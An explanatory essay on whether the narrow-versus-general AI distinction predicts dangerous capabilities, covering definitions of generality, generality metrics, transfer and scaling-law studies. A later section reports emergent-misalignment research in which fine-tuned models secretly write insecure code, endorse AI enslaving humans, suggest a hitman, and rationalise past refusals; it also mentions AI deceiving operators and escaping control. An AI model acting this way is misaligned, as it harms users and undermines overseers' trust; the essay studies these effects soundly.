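# Does the distinction between narrow and general AI help predict dangerous capabilities?

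## What do "narrow" and "general" mean, and what would it take to predict danger?

Researchers and lawmakers commonly sort artificial intelligence (AI) systems by how many kinds of task they can perform. A narrow system performs one task or a few closely related ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can perform many kinds of task, or developers can adapt it to them. Many people also treat the distinction as a rough guide to danger. They worry that general systems, rather than narrow ones, might help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, or might escape human control.

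Whether the distinction between narrow and general AI helps predict danger depends mostly on evidence, but partly on definitions. "General" has meant several things over the years, and the same system can count as narrow or general depending on whose definition you use.

### Where the terms came from

The older terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" are about whether computers can have minds, not how many tasks they can do. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher Searle (1980) used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". A chess program that truly understood chess would show that strong AI was right even if it could do nothing else, while a machine that did every human job without understanding any of them would not. People now often say "weak AI" when they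 mean narrow AI, which confuses breadth with understanding. We can mostly set aside Searle's question when predicting danger, because a program can find a flaw in a bank's software whether or not it understands anything.

"Narrow AI" concerns breadth. The AI researcher Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked up the term from a book by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. He used it for systems that are highly intelligent in some narrow domain, such as IBM's chess program Deep Blue and the Stanford car that had recently won a contest for driverless vehicles. He was discussing research strategy rather than danger, and complained that decades of progress on such programs had contributed little towards more general AI.

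His preferred contrast was artificial general intelligence, or AGI. According to Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, the phrase first appeared in a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud about military technologies, and Goertzel and Shane Legg later popularised it among computer scientists. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Other definitions are based on the ability to learn new tasks, or on matching human resourcefulness and reliability. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a table of competing definitions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, which is roughly what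 the term means here.

"General-purpose AI" is a much less demanding term. A general-purpose model only has to do a variety of things, not do them as well as a person. Today's language models easily qualify, since they write code, summarise documents and answer questions in chemistry and law. Hardly anyone used the term before the European Union began work on its AI Act, according to *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023). Legal definitions are looser still. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that few capture generality at all.

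If a writer says that a danger "requires general AI" and means AGI, the danger may be some way off. If the writer means a general-purpose model, widely used products already meet the requirement.

### Three kinds of breadth

Even in "general-purpose", the word "general" conflates the breadth of a model's training data, the breadth of the tasks it performs and the breadth of the uses people find for it. Among the definitions that Uuk and colleagues collected from the European debate, Engler and Renda's emphasized training on especially large datasets. Gutierrez and colleagues emphasized whether a system could accomplish a range of distinct tasks, including some that nobody had specifically trained it for. Gahntz and Pershan emphasized the purposes a system could serve, including ones the provider never foresaw.

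Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, start with how a model learns. In their account, a task-specific system learns from examples labeled with the right answer for one chosen task. A general-purpose model learns by self-supervision, in which the developer hides words in ordinary text and the model learns to fill them in, so the answers come from the text itself. In doing so, the model builds an internal representation that is also useful for many other tasks. If a bank fine-tunes such a model (trains it further on a smaller, more specific dataset) to predict who will repay a loan, Wang and colleagues would still count it as general-purpose because it retains that representation, though a customer who saw only the loan tool would probably call it narrow.

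Measuring generality by counting tasks depends on what counts as one task. Uuk and colleagues point to O\*NET, a database of occupations, which has a list of 19,500 task statements and another of about 300 broader work activities. On the longer list, "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on economic policies are separate tasks. The same system could therefore score as broad or limited depending on which list is used.

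A system's breadth of use can differ from both. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape, is hard to classify. Morris and colleagues classify it as narrow because it performs a single task. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, a later version, as general-purpose, along with Evo 2, a model for analysing and designing genomes. The difference between versions doesn't explain the disagreement, because Bengio and colleagues reason that scientists can apply protein-structure models in general to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or where small molecules will bind. Specialised models that predict or design biological structures are called biological design tools. They are among the first systems people cite when arguing that narrow AI can be dangerous, and that argument depends on whether they count as narrow.

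The three kinds of breadth matter for danger in different ways. Broad training data affect what a model may have learned without anyone intending it. The range of tasks is closest to what the model can do, and so to what a test can measure. Breadth of use has more to do with who will get hold of the model and what they will try.

A model is the trained program itself, while a system is one or more models together with whatever surrounds them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that adds a chat window, web access and other components. Some additions restrict the model, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests. Others extend what it can do, such as the software (developers call it "scaffolding") that lets a model plan, use tools and act on a computer. So a harmless product may contain a model with a dangerous ability, and a fairly limited model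 may become much more capable once someone attaches tools to it.

The video game AI Dungeon could do more than its purpose suggested. Its makers customised GPT-3, an early large language model, for fantasy role-playing. Uuk and colleagues recount that players who typed the right prompts could reach the rest of GPT-3's abilities through the game. A label based on the game's purpose would have missed those abilities.

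### Two attempts to measure generality

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify AI systems on a grid of performance and generality, which most definitions of AGI mix together. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. From the "Competent" level upwards, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English.

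| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | crowdwork platforms, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 (2023 versions) |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
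| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none |

The most useful cell for thinking about danger is the bottom of the narrow column, which includes AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish. A system can outperform every human at one task and be useless at everything else, and the definition of "narrow" doesn't require that task to be harmless.

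The placements date from September 2023 and are no guide to current models. Morris and colleagues gave mathematics as an example of a field where language models were still "Emerging", but Bengio and colleagues report that by July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had reached gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The grid itself still applies, but it has gaps. Morris and colleagues don't settle which tasks should count or what share of them a system must master, and they offer no benchmark. The same family of models can also fall into two cells. They rated the language models of 2023 "Emerging AGI" overall and "Competent Narrow AI" at some tasks, such as writing short essays.

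Another objection is that the columns divide generality only into narrow and general, while performance has several levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose a graded scale for generality too, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes as five levels based on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters. The objection seems right, though limited. A model that handles all of molecular biology and little else is broader than Stockfish and narrower than a chatbot, and a two-way label loses that information.

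Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) define generality more mathematically in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They call an agent (a person, an animal or a program) fully general if it succeeds on all tasks up to some level of difficulty, whatever that level is. An agent with modest ability across all kinds of task can therefore be more general than one that excels at only a few.

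The definition begins with a curve. Let $\psi_j(h)$ be the average success of agent $j$ on tasks of difficulty $h$, from 0 for total failure to 1 for total success. Capability is the area under that curve:

$$\Psi_j = \int_0^\infty \psi_j(h)\,dh$$

Next comes a quantity that grows when the successes lie further out, among the harder tasks:

$$M_j = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi_j(h)\,dh$$

From these two they define spread, $S_j$, and generality, $\Gamma_j$, which is its reciprocal:

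$$S_j = \sqrt{2M_j - \Psi_j^2}, \qquad \Gamma_j = \frac{1}{S_j}$$

Spread measures how far an agent's results depart from a pattern in which it succeeds at every task up to some difficulty and fails at every harder one. The smaller the spread, the higher the generality.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and three invented agents each have a capability of 5. Ada solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. Her $M$ is 12.5, her spread is zero and her generality is infinite. Ben solves a random half of the tasks at every difficulty, so his spread is 5 and his generality is 0.2. Cy fails everything below difficulty 5 and solves everything above it. His spread is about 7.1 and his generality is about 0.14, the lowest possible for an agent with his capability on this difficulty scale. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also rescale generality to run from −1 to +1, which gives Ada +1,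 Ben 0 and Cy −1.

Capability and generality can also separate in real agents. On a test that asks for the next letter in a series, two simple programs built around arithmetic progressions scored well on capability but were less general than most of the 48 people in the comparison. They could solve some hard series based on arithmetic progressions but failed easy ones of other types. Among 496 people who attempted a set of mazes, capability and normalised generality were almost uncorrelated (0.03). But on an object-recognition test that compared people, monkeys and neural networks, the correlation was 0.92, although Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the experiment's design may have produced this correlation.

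A fully general agent that can solve one task can also solve every easier one, so comparing its capability with the difficulty of a dangerous task would be enough to predict whether it could do that task. For a specialist, this comparison would not be enough. In principle, then, generality makes a system's abilities easier to predict, but not necessarily more dangerous.

In practice the approach needs a common scale of difficulty, and it is hard to see how anyone would place a virology problem and a software flaw on one scale without a good deal of guesswork. The choice of scale matters, too. In a flower-classification exercise, a change in the measure of difficulty changed which program came out as the most general. And each of these experiments covered a single family of tasks, so a high score on mazes means that a person copes with all the mazes up to some difficulty. It doesn't mean breadth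 in the sense that people have in mind when they call a chatbot general. (Nor is the metric the same as the general factor, a statistic about how scores vary together across a whole population.)

### What counts as dangerous

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause or substantially assist severe harm if somebody misused the system or it escaped human control. Whether the assistance is substantial depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does at the task with the system than without it, for instance with a search engine and a textbook instead.

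The definition concerns ability, which is easily confused with propensity, access and harm. Propensity is how readily a model does something harmful. A developer can lower it by training the model to refuse requests for help with an attack, but the model keeps the knowledge it would need to help. Access is who can use the model and under what restrictions. A company can keep a model on its own servers behind filters, or it can publish the weights (the numbers that make the model work), which it can never recall. Harm is what actually happens, and it depends on much besides the model. For biological weapons, for example, Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold people back.

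The ability to find flaws in software is a dangerous capability. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The same ability helps defenders fix flaws and attackers exploit them. A model has this dangerous capability even if it refuses every attacker, only defenders can log in, and no attack ever follows. Morris and colleagues similarly treat capabilities as prerequisites for risk, which also depends substantially on the interface, the task and the user.

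Propensity and access are still important. A very capable model that nobody can misuse may be less worrying than a mediocre one that anybody can download. But a narrow-or-general label is at least plausibly related to what a system can do, while there is little reason to expect it to predict a company's release policy.

### Three claims, and what prediction means

People who use the label "narrow" or "general" to predict danger may be making any of three claims, each of which requires different evidence.

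The claim that general systems are more likely to be dangerous than narrow ones is about rates, so one harmless chatbot or one dangerous protein model doesn't refute it. Settling it requires comparing many systems.

The claim that narrow systems are safe is absolute, so one solid exception would refute it. Few people would state it so bluntly, but talking as though catastrophic risk begins with AGI implies it. The news outlet Transformer argues in *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* that narrow expertise in a dangerous domain, such as biology or cyberattacks, is enough for disaster. The argument is fair, but the piece mostly asserts that narrow systems could cause a disaster and doesn't document one that has.

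*Some dangers require generality.* Transformer accepts this for loss of control, which it says relies on the existence of AGI. Morris and colleagues similarly expect extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators to pursue a goal they didn't intend, to emerge mostly at the top two levels of the general column. They expect the risks from narrow systems to come more from how people use them. But a model might be worse than people at many things and still have the particular mix of skills needed to escape control, so evidence for this claim has to show which abilities are necessary and whether they can occur together only in a broad system.

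The claim about rates can be true while the claim about safety is false. An invented example shows how. Suppose there are 100 AI systems, that testers have examined all of them equally carefully, and that the results are these:

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 12 | 8 | 20 | 60% |
| Narrow | 4 | 76 | 80 | 5% |
| All | 16 | 84 | 100 | 16% |

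Someone who knows nothing about a system would put the chance that it is dangerous at 16%. They should raise that estimate to 60% if they learn that the system is general, or lower it to 5% if they learn that it is narrow. Since a general system is twelve times as likely to be dangerous as a narrow one, a regulator with time to test only 20 systems would do well to start with the general ones.

Yet 4 of the 16 dangerous systems are narrow, so a rule that exempted narrow systems from testing would miss a quarter of the dangerous ones. It could miss more than a quarter of the potential harm if one of those four is the most dangerous, since the table doesn't measure how much harm each system could do. The rule would also require unnecessary tests of 8 harmless general systems.

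Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge such a rule. Calling every general system dangerous and every narrow one safe gives the right answer for 88 of the 100 systems, but calling all 100 safe gives the right answer for 84 and misses every dangerous one.

Real evidence is messier than the table in at least two ways. Testers may spend their time on general models and seldom examine narrow ones, which would make the 5% too low. The 20 general systems may also be the largest, with the most training and the highest scores on ordinary tests. Size or test scores might then predict danger just as well, and knowing that a system is general would add little. A useful predictor has to improve on the information people already have, and they have to be able to apply it before anyone has found the danger.

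How well the label predicts danger also depends on who classifies the systems. Suppose the four dangerous narrow systems are all protein-structure models, and an official who agrees with Bengio and colleagues reclassifies only those four as general. The table now has 24 general systems, 16 of them dangerous, and 76 narrow systems, none of them dangerous. The "general" label now covers all the dangerous systems instead of three-quarters of them, even though the systems themselves haven't changed.

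## Why does training on one task sometimes produce ability at others?

To guess what else a system might be able to do, including anything dangerous, you need to know how training on some tasks affects its performance on others. Researchers call this effect transfer, and it can hurt performance as well as improve it. Without transfer, a list of a system's training tasks would be a complete guide to its abilities, so a chess program would need testing only on chess. But if training on one task always improved performance on others, any capable system might be able to do almost anything.

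### How ability spreads

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model is a neural network whose parameters start out random. During training, it predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and an algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the correct word more likely. This process repeats billions of times.

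Guessing the next word takes different skills in different texts. Finishing the sentence "the capital of Peru is" takes some geography, closing the right bracket in a computer program takes some grasp of code, and completing the last line of a worked sum takes arithmetic. Training on this one seemingly narrow task therefore rewards many skills at once, provided that the text contains occasions to use them.

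A network has a limited number of parameters, so it performs better if it reuses what it learns across tasks. During training it forms features, which are internal patterns of activity that respond to something in the input. A feature that tracks what a later word refers to would be useful in a novel, a contract and a program. When training on one of these improves the feature, performance on the others improves too. Sharing features can also hurt performance, because training may change a feature to suit one task and make it less useful for another.

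Fine-tuning begins with these features already in place. A developer with a few thousand examples of a new task doesn't have to teach the model to read, so the examples mainly have to connect existing features to a new kind of output. This explains why transfer is possible, but not how much of it to expect or between which tasks.

### What can theory guarantee?

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do when it moves from one setting to another. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of one group of users (the source) and then has to work for a new user (the target). Leaving aside a term for sampling error, the bound is

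$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error rate of the filter $h$ on the source and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is its error rate on the target. The divergence $d$ measures how different the two collections of email are. Any two filters of the kind under consideration disagree on some fraction of the source and some fraction of the target. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these fractions for any such pair, so half of it lies between 0 and 1. The term $\lambda$ is the sum of the two error rates of the best joint predictor, the single filter for which that sum is lowest.

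If a filter gets 3% of the original users' email wrong, half the divergence is 10 percentage points and $\lambda$ is 4 points, the filter will get at most 17% of the new user's email wrong. If half the divergence were 95 points instead, the limit would be 102%, which is higher than any possible error rate.

The divergence is fairly easy to estimate from unlabelled email in both collections. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labelled examples from the target, which people usually lack, so in practice they assume $\lambda$ is small. When it is large, no filter of that kind does well on both collections, and training on the source alone is unlikely to produce one that works well on the target.

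The theorem covers classifiers that choose between two labels, which are very different from models that write programs. It also limits only how large the error can be, which can reassure someone who wants transfer to happen. It doesn't limit how good a model can be at a task nobody trained it for, which is what someone worried about dangerous skills needs. Transfer between two domains can be excellent even when they look so different that the bound is useless.

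For language models, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives guarantees that rely on labelled examples from the target domain. It covers four domains, including mathematics, general reasoning and SQL (a language for querying databases). All twelve pairings of a training domain with a different test domain produced an informative bound, and nine showed an improvement over the original model. Training on mathematics helped in every other domain, by 25.9 points in general reasoning, while training on SQL made mathematics about 4 points worse. In Ben-David and colleagues' formula, the divergence and $\lambda$ are the same whichever domain is the source, so those two terms can't explain transfer that works mostly in one direction.

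### Measuring transfer in units of data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much one kind of data is worth in terms of another. At OpenAI, they trained language models of many sizes to predict code in the programming language Python. Some models started from scratch. Others first went through pretraining on 24 billion characters of ordinary text from websites, books and Wikipedia. Hernandez and colleagues then worked out how much extra Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to predict code as well as the pretrained one. They call this quantity the effective data transferred, $D_T$, and found that it follows a simple law:

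$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,(N)^{\beta}$$

$D_F$ is the number of characters of Python in the fine-tuning data, $N$ is the number of parameters and $k$ is a constant. For transfer from text to Python, $k$ was about 19,000, $\alpha$ was 0.18 and $\beta$ was 0.38. Increasing the fine-tuning data tenfold therefore multiplies the transfer by $10^{0.18}$, or about 1.5, and increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies it by $10^{0.38}$, or about 2.4.

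For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, less than the text of a typical novel, the formula gives about 142 million characters of effective data, a multiplier of about 470. Hernandez and colleagues put the multiplier for this case at roughly 1,000, so the formula is within a factor of about two. With ten times as much Python, the multiplier falls to about 72. Pretraining helps most where specialised data are scarce, and it helps large models more than small ones. Someone with little specialised data can therefore get far more out of it by starting with a large general-purpose model than by building a narrow system from scratch.

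Pretraining can also hurt performance. The smallest models, with about a million parameters, did worse with pretraining than without it when they were then trained on more than 100 million characters of Python. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification" because the early training seems to set the parameters in a way that later data can't easily change. They didn't establish whether it affects large models, or whether more careful tuning would fix it.

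The law itself comes from one pair of data types, and it holds only while Python is scarce. It also concerns how well a model predicts code, which isn't quite the same as writing a program that works. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), which used a model with 2.8 billion parameters, proposes a different formula for the prediction error $L$ after pretraining on $p$ units of data and fine-tuning on $f$:

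$$L = \left(A\,p^{-\alpha} + G\right) f^{-\beta} + E$$

The exponents here use familiar letters but are new quantities. $E$ is the error that would remain however much data the model had, because no text is perfectly predictable. $G$ is the "transfer gap", which stays constant as pretraining grows and the term $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ shrinks towards zero. If this formula is right, more pretraining on the same sort of data eventually stops helping with a given task, and only data from the task itself can improve performance further. According to the study, other formulas might fit better.

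### Does practice at mathematics help elsewhere?

In many recent experiments, researchers train a pretrained language model further on mathematics alone, then test it on other subjects. Mathematics is convenient because a program can check the answers. Researchers use two main training methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce worked solutions word by word, often ones written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a program scores the final answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

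*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. RL raised the success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, and SFT lowered it to 3.4%. A navigation task switched from compass directions in training to "left" and "right" in the test. The share of correct steps started at 80.8%, rose to 91.8% with RL and fell to 1.3% with SFT. But each test was a variation on the task used in training, so the study is better evidence about how rigidly a model applies what it learned than about whether training on one task helps with an unrelated one.

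Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, took on the broader question. They trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics problems using each method, then tested it on a wide range of subjects. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

| Test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
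| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

RL on mathematics raised scores on every test here, though only slightly on instruction following. SFT raised the mathematics, science and planning scores and lowered the other four. The planning test deserves some suspicion because it dominates the averages. Without it, the mean of the science, programming and medicine scores rises by less than one point with SFT and by about 9.5 points with RL.

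The apparent difference between the two methods now looks more like a difference in how people had used them. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the weak result by training for one pass on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions, then kept going for eight passes. Scores on several other subjects fell at first, so stopping early would have suggested that SFT doesn't transfer, but they later recovered and finished above where they had started. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the programming score rose from 37.5% to 55.1% and the graduate-level science score from 44.1% to 63.3%.

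The amount of data also mattered. RL typically trains on several attempts at each question, while SFT in these comparisons used one solution. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues gave SFT as many examples as RL, about 138,000, including attempts with wrong answers. SFT then matched RL on tests of general reasoning, and did better with a well-chosen mixture of examples. Hou and colleagues suggest that larger collections help because they include more unusual ways to solve a problem, and that these methods are useful in other subjects. An earlier paper, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), also attributes SFT's weak generalization to restricted data rather than to the method itself.

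Ren and colleagues also trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a toy game in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target. The solutions contain hardly any knowledge and consist of trying something, checking it and backing up. Even so, the model's score in graduate-level science rose from 44.1% to 53.0%, and its score in competition mathematics rose from 14.7% to 41.7%. Training on real mathematics problems whose solutions left out the trial and error raised the competition score only to 17.0%. The model seems to have learned a way of working that it could apply to knowledge it already had.

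If so, the subject of the extra training may not matter much. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found something close to this. They ran RL on a 4-billion-parameter model with 5,000 prompts from different sources. Training on mathematics raised its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 58.5% to 82.9%. Training on ordinary chat prompts, with a second model scoring the replies, raised it to 82.3% and improved the model's mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. Mathematics training helped less with conversation. On one conversation test, the original model's replies won 4.3% of comparisons, compared with 29.9% after mathematics training and 61.2% after chat training.

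When such different kinds of training produce nearly the same gain in programming, the most likely explanation is that the model learned most of the skill in pretraining and RL taught it to use that skill more reliably. However, when Yin and colleagues let the models make up to 32 attempts at each competition mathematics problem, the trained models still solved more problems than the original did, which greater reliability alone wouldn't obviously explain.

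Results have been less encouraging for agents, meaning models that act over many steps. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model in one simulated setting at a time and tested it in others. The settings were an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In preliminary runs, scores in unfamiliar settings fell as training went on, so the aim became to limit the loss. Training on Sokoban prepared the model for the laboratory better than training in the household did, even though the household and laboratory tasks are much alike. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how much information the agent has to sift at each step and how much planning the task requires.

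Training on a grid puzzle helps with laboratory work, and training on a number game helps with science. Such cases make it hard to predict a system's abilities from a description of its training, because how similar two tasks look may be a poor guide to how many skills they share.

### One objective, one game

OpenAI trained the language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) to predict the next word in text, much of it from the web. Neither had a component built for translation or summarising, but both could translate, summarise and answer questions to some degree, GPT-3 much better than GPT-2. GPT-3 could also pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. Hernandez and colleagues note that including examples raised its scores on a set of language tests by 10 to 15 points.

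It isn't clear how much of GPT-3's ability at these tasks is transfer in the strict sense. The web contains translations, summaries and lists of questions with answers, so GPT-3 had practised many of the tasks even though nobody had chosen them. Its developers still could not tell from the training objective which abilities it would have.

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) is the opposite case. Its learning method was general, since the same algorithm mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. But each game had its own trained network. Hernandez and colleagues mention that AlphaZero played 140 million games of Go, starting from scratch. This practice made the network superhuman at Go but gave it no skill at anything else. A general method can therefore produce a narrow system, and people who discuss AlphaZero as a step towards general AI sometimes confuse the method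 with the system.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses similar examples to describe two possible worlds. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, illustrates a "contingent" world, in which developers have to work on each ability separately, while early language models illustrate a "deep" one, in which a single underlying ability improves everything.

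Video generators suggest that the pattern extends beyond text. These models learn to produce video, roughly as language models learn to continue text. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Veo 3 on visual tasks by giving it a picture and an instruction and examining the video it produced. To solve a maze, for example, the model had to show a red circle sliding along the path to a green one without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved small mazes within ten tries 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced about six months earlier.

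In tests on 62 informal tasks and 7 measured ones, Veo 3 could also trace the edges of objects, separate them from the background, edit pictures and complete symmetrical patterns. Specialised systems were still better at the tasks they were built for. On edge detection, Veo 3 scored 0.77 and the best specialist scored 0.90. But Google's service passes each instruction through a language model before the video model receives it, and for some puzzles that language model probably found the answer. Wiedemer and colleagues found that a strong language model couldn't reliably solve mazes, symmetry tasks or robot navigation from the picture on its own. For those tasks, at least, the ability seems to belong to the video model.

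### When behaviour spreads instead of skill

In the most surprising example of transfer, narrow training changed what a model was inclined to do. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As intended, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But in conversations unrelated to code, it also asserted that AI should enslave humans and suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. It gave harmful answers like these to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues, who first released these findings in February 2025, call the effect emergent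 misalignment.

Betley and colleagues found no such effect when they trained the model on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Because the insecure code was identical, its flaws alone can't explain the effect. The researchers suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers, and so learns to be the sort of assistant that would secretly sabotage a user's program.

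Studies of these models' internals support that idea. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on bad answers in many domains strengthens the same few features, including one that represents a "toxic persona". Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models. Directly turning these features up made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and turning them down brought misbehaving models almost back to normal. Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant structure in a model before any harmful fine-tuning.

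This is the shared-feature mechanism again, but here it spreads a propensity rather than a competence. The main test uses questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and the score is how often the reply is malicious. It doesn't measure whether the model can do anything it couldn't do before. GPT-4o could already write a sentence recommending a hitman, but it didn't. Vetter and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence, because they brought out the behaviour just by adjusting a feature, which teaches the model nothing. The damage also seems easier to undo than a newly learned skill might be. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a small amount of harmless training data, even on an unrelated subject, can reverse it.

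Researchers dispute how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it sensitive to apparently trivial properties of the training data. Models at first seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but much of that recovery came from a difference in the length of the answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. This casts some doubt on claims about how easily misalignment goes away, but less on the finding that narrow training can cause it.

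Propensity and competence are easy to mix up in testing. Ren and colleagues found that mathematics training with long worked solutions made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The models would begin with a warning, talk themselves round with phrases such as "for educational purposes", and then answer. Such rationalisations appeared in 67.3% of responses after the training and 6.3% before it. A tester who looked only at the answers might think that mathematics had taught the model something dangerous, when it had mostly worn down the model's refusals. (Models that had trained on insecure code behaved differently, and usually went on refusing openly harmful requests.)

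Emergent misalignment is poor evidence that narrow training creates dangerous skills, though people sometimes cite it as such. It can still do harm. A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model for one narrow job may change how the model behaves everywhere else, and a model more willing to cause harm can do more damage with the abilities it already has.

### What separates the cases?

Pretraining seems to matter most. Ren and colleagues trained four models from one family on the same mathematics examples. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, improved across many subjects. The smallest, with 1.7 billion, gained little or got worse on every test, including mathematics, and kept producing long-winded answers that imitated the look of reasoning. Size alone isn't the explanation, because training on Countdown also did much less for a 20-billion-parameter model from another family that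 had begun with weaker reasoning scores. A model needs something for the new training to build on, and AlphaZero had no pretraining. Emergent misalignment follows the same pattern. It was nearly absent in the weaker models Betley and colleagues tried and strongest in the most capable ones.

Breadth of data matters mostly during pretraining. Hernandez and colleagues replaced half of the ordinary text with code in languages other than Python. They estimated that this would give a model the size of GPT-3 a head start equivalent to 4.1 billion characters of Python, instead of 370 million, though this estimate extends their formula well beyond the sizes they tested. In later training, Yin and colleagues found that breadth made less difference to some skills, such as programming, than one might expect. But it still affected what a model lost. Liu and colleagues gave one model an intermediate round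 of training on several settings before RL. Its performance held up in those settings and dropped significantly in the ones left out.

The format of the task also affects whether an ability can spread and whether anyone will notice it. AlphaZero's network takes in a board position and outputs a move, so it couldn't express any other skill. Text and video can represent almost any task, but small details of format still affect performance. Veo 3 separated objects better against a green background than a white one, perhaps because its training videos included so many green screens. On the symmetry task, success rates differed by as much as 64 percentage points between the best and worst wordings of the instruction. In another of Betley and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on sinister number sequences misbehaved most when the questions had the same layout as the training data.

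Answer format can also create false evidence about transfer. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, one model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro after SFT on mathematics. Blind guessing would earn about 10%, because the test is multiple choice with up to ten options. A score this far below chance probably means the model stopped giving answers in a form the scoring program can parse, and its knowledge may be intact. A low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation could be misleading for the same reason.

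The word "narrow" therefore covers systems that differ greatly in what else they might be able to do. We can safely assume that a Go network can do little besides play Go, because it has no pretraining, its data comes from one game and it can only output moves. That assumption isn't safe for a product such as AI Dungeon, which uses a broadly trained model and outputs free text.

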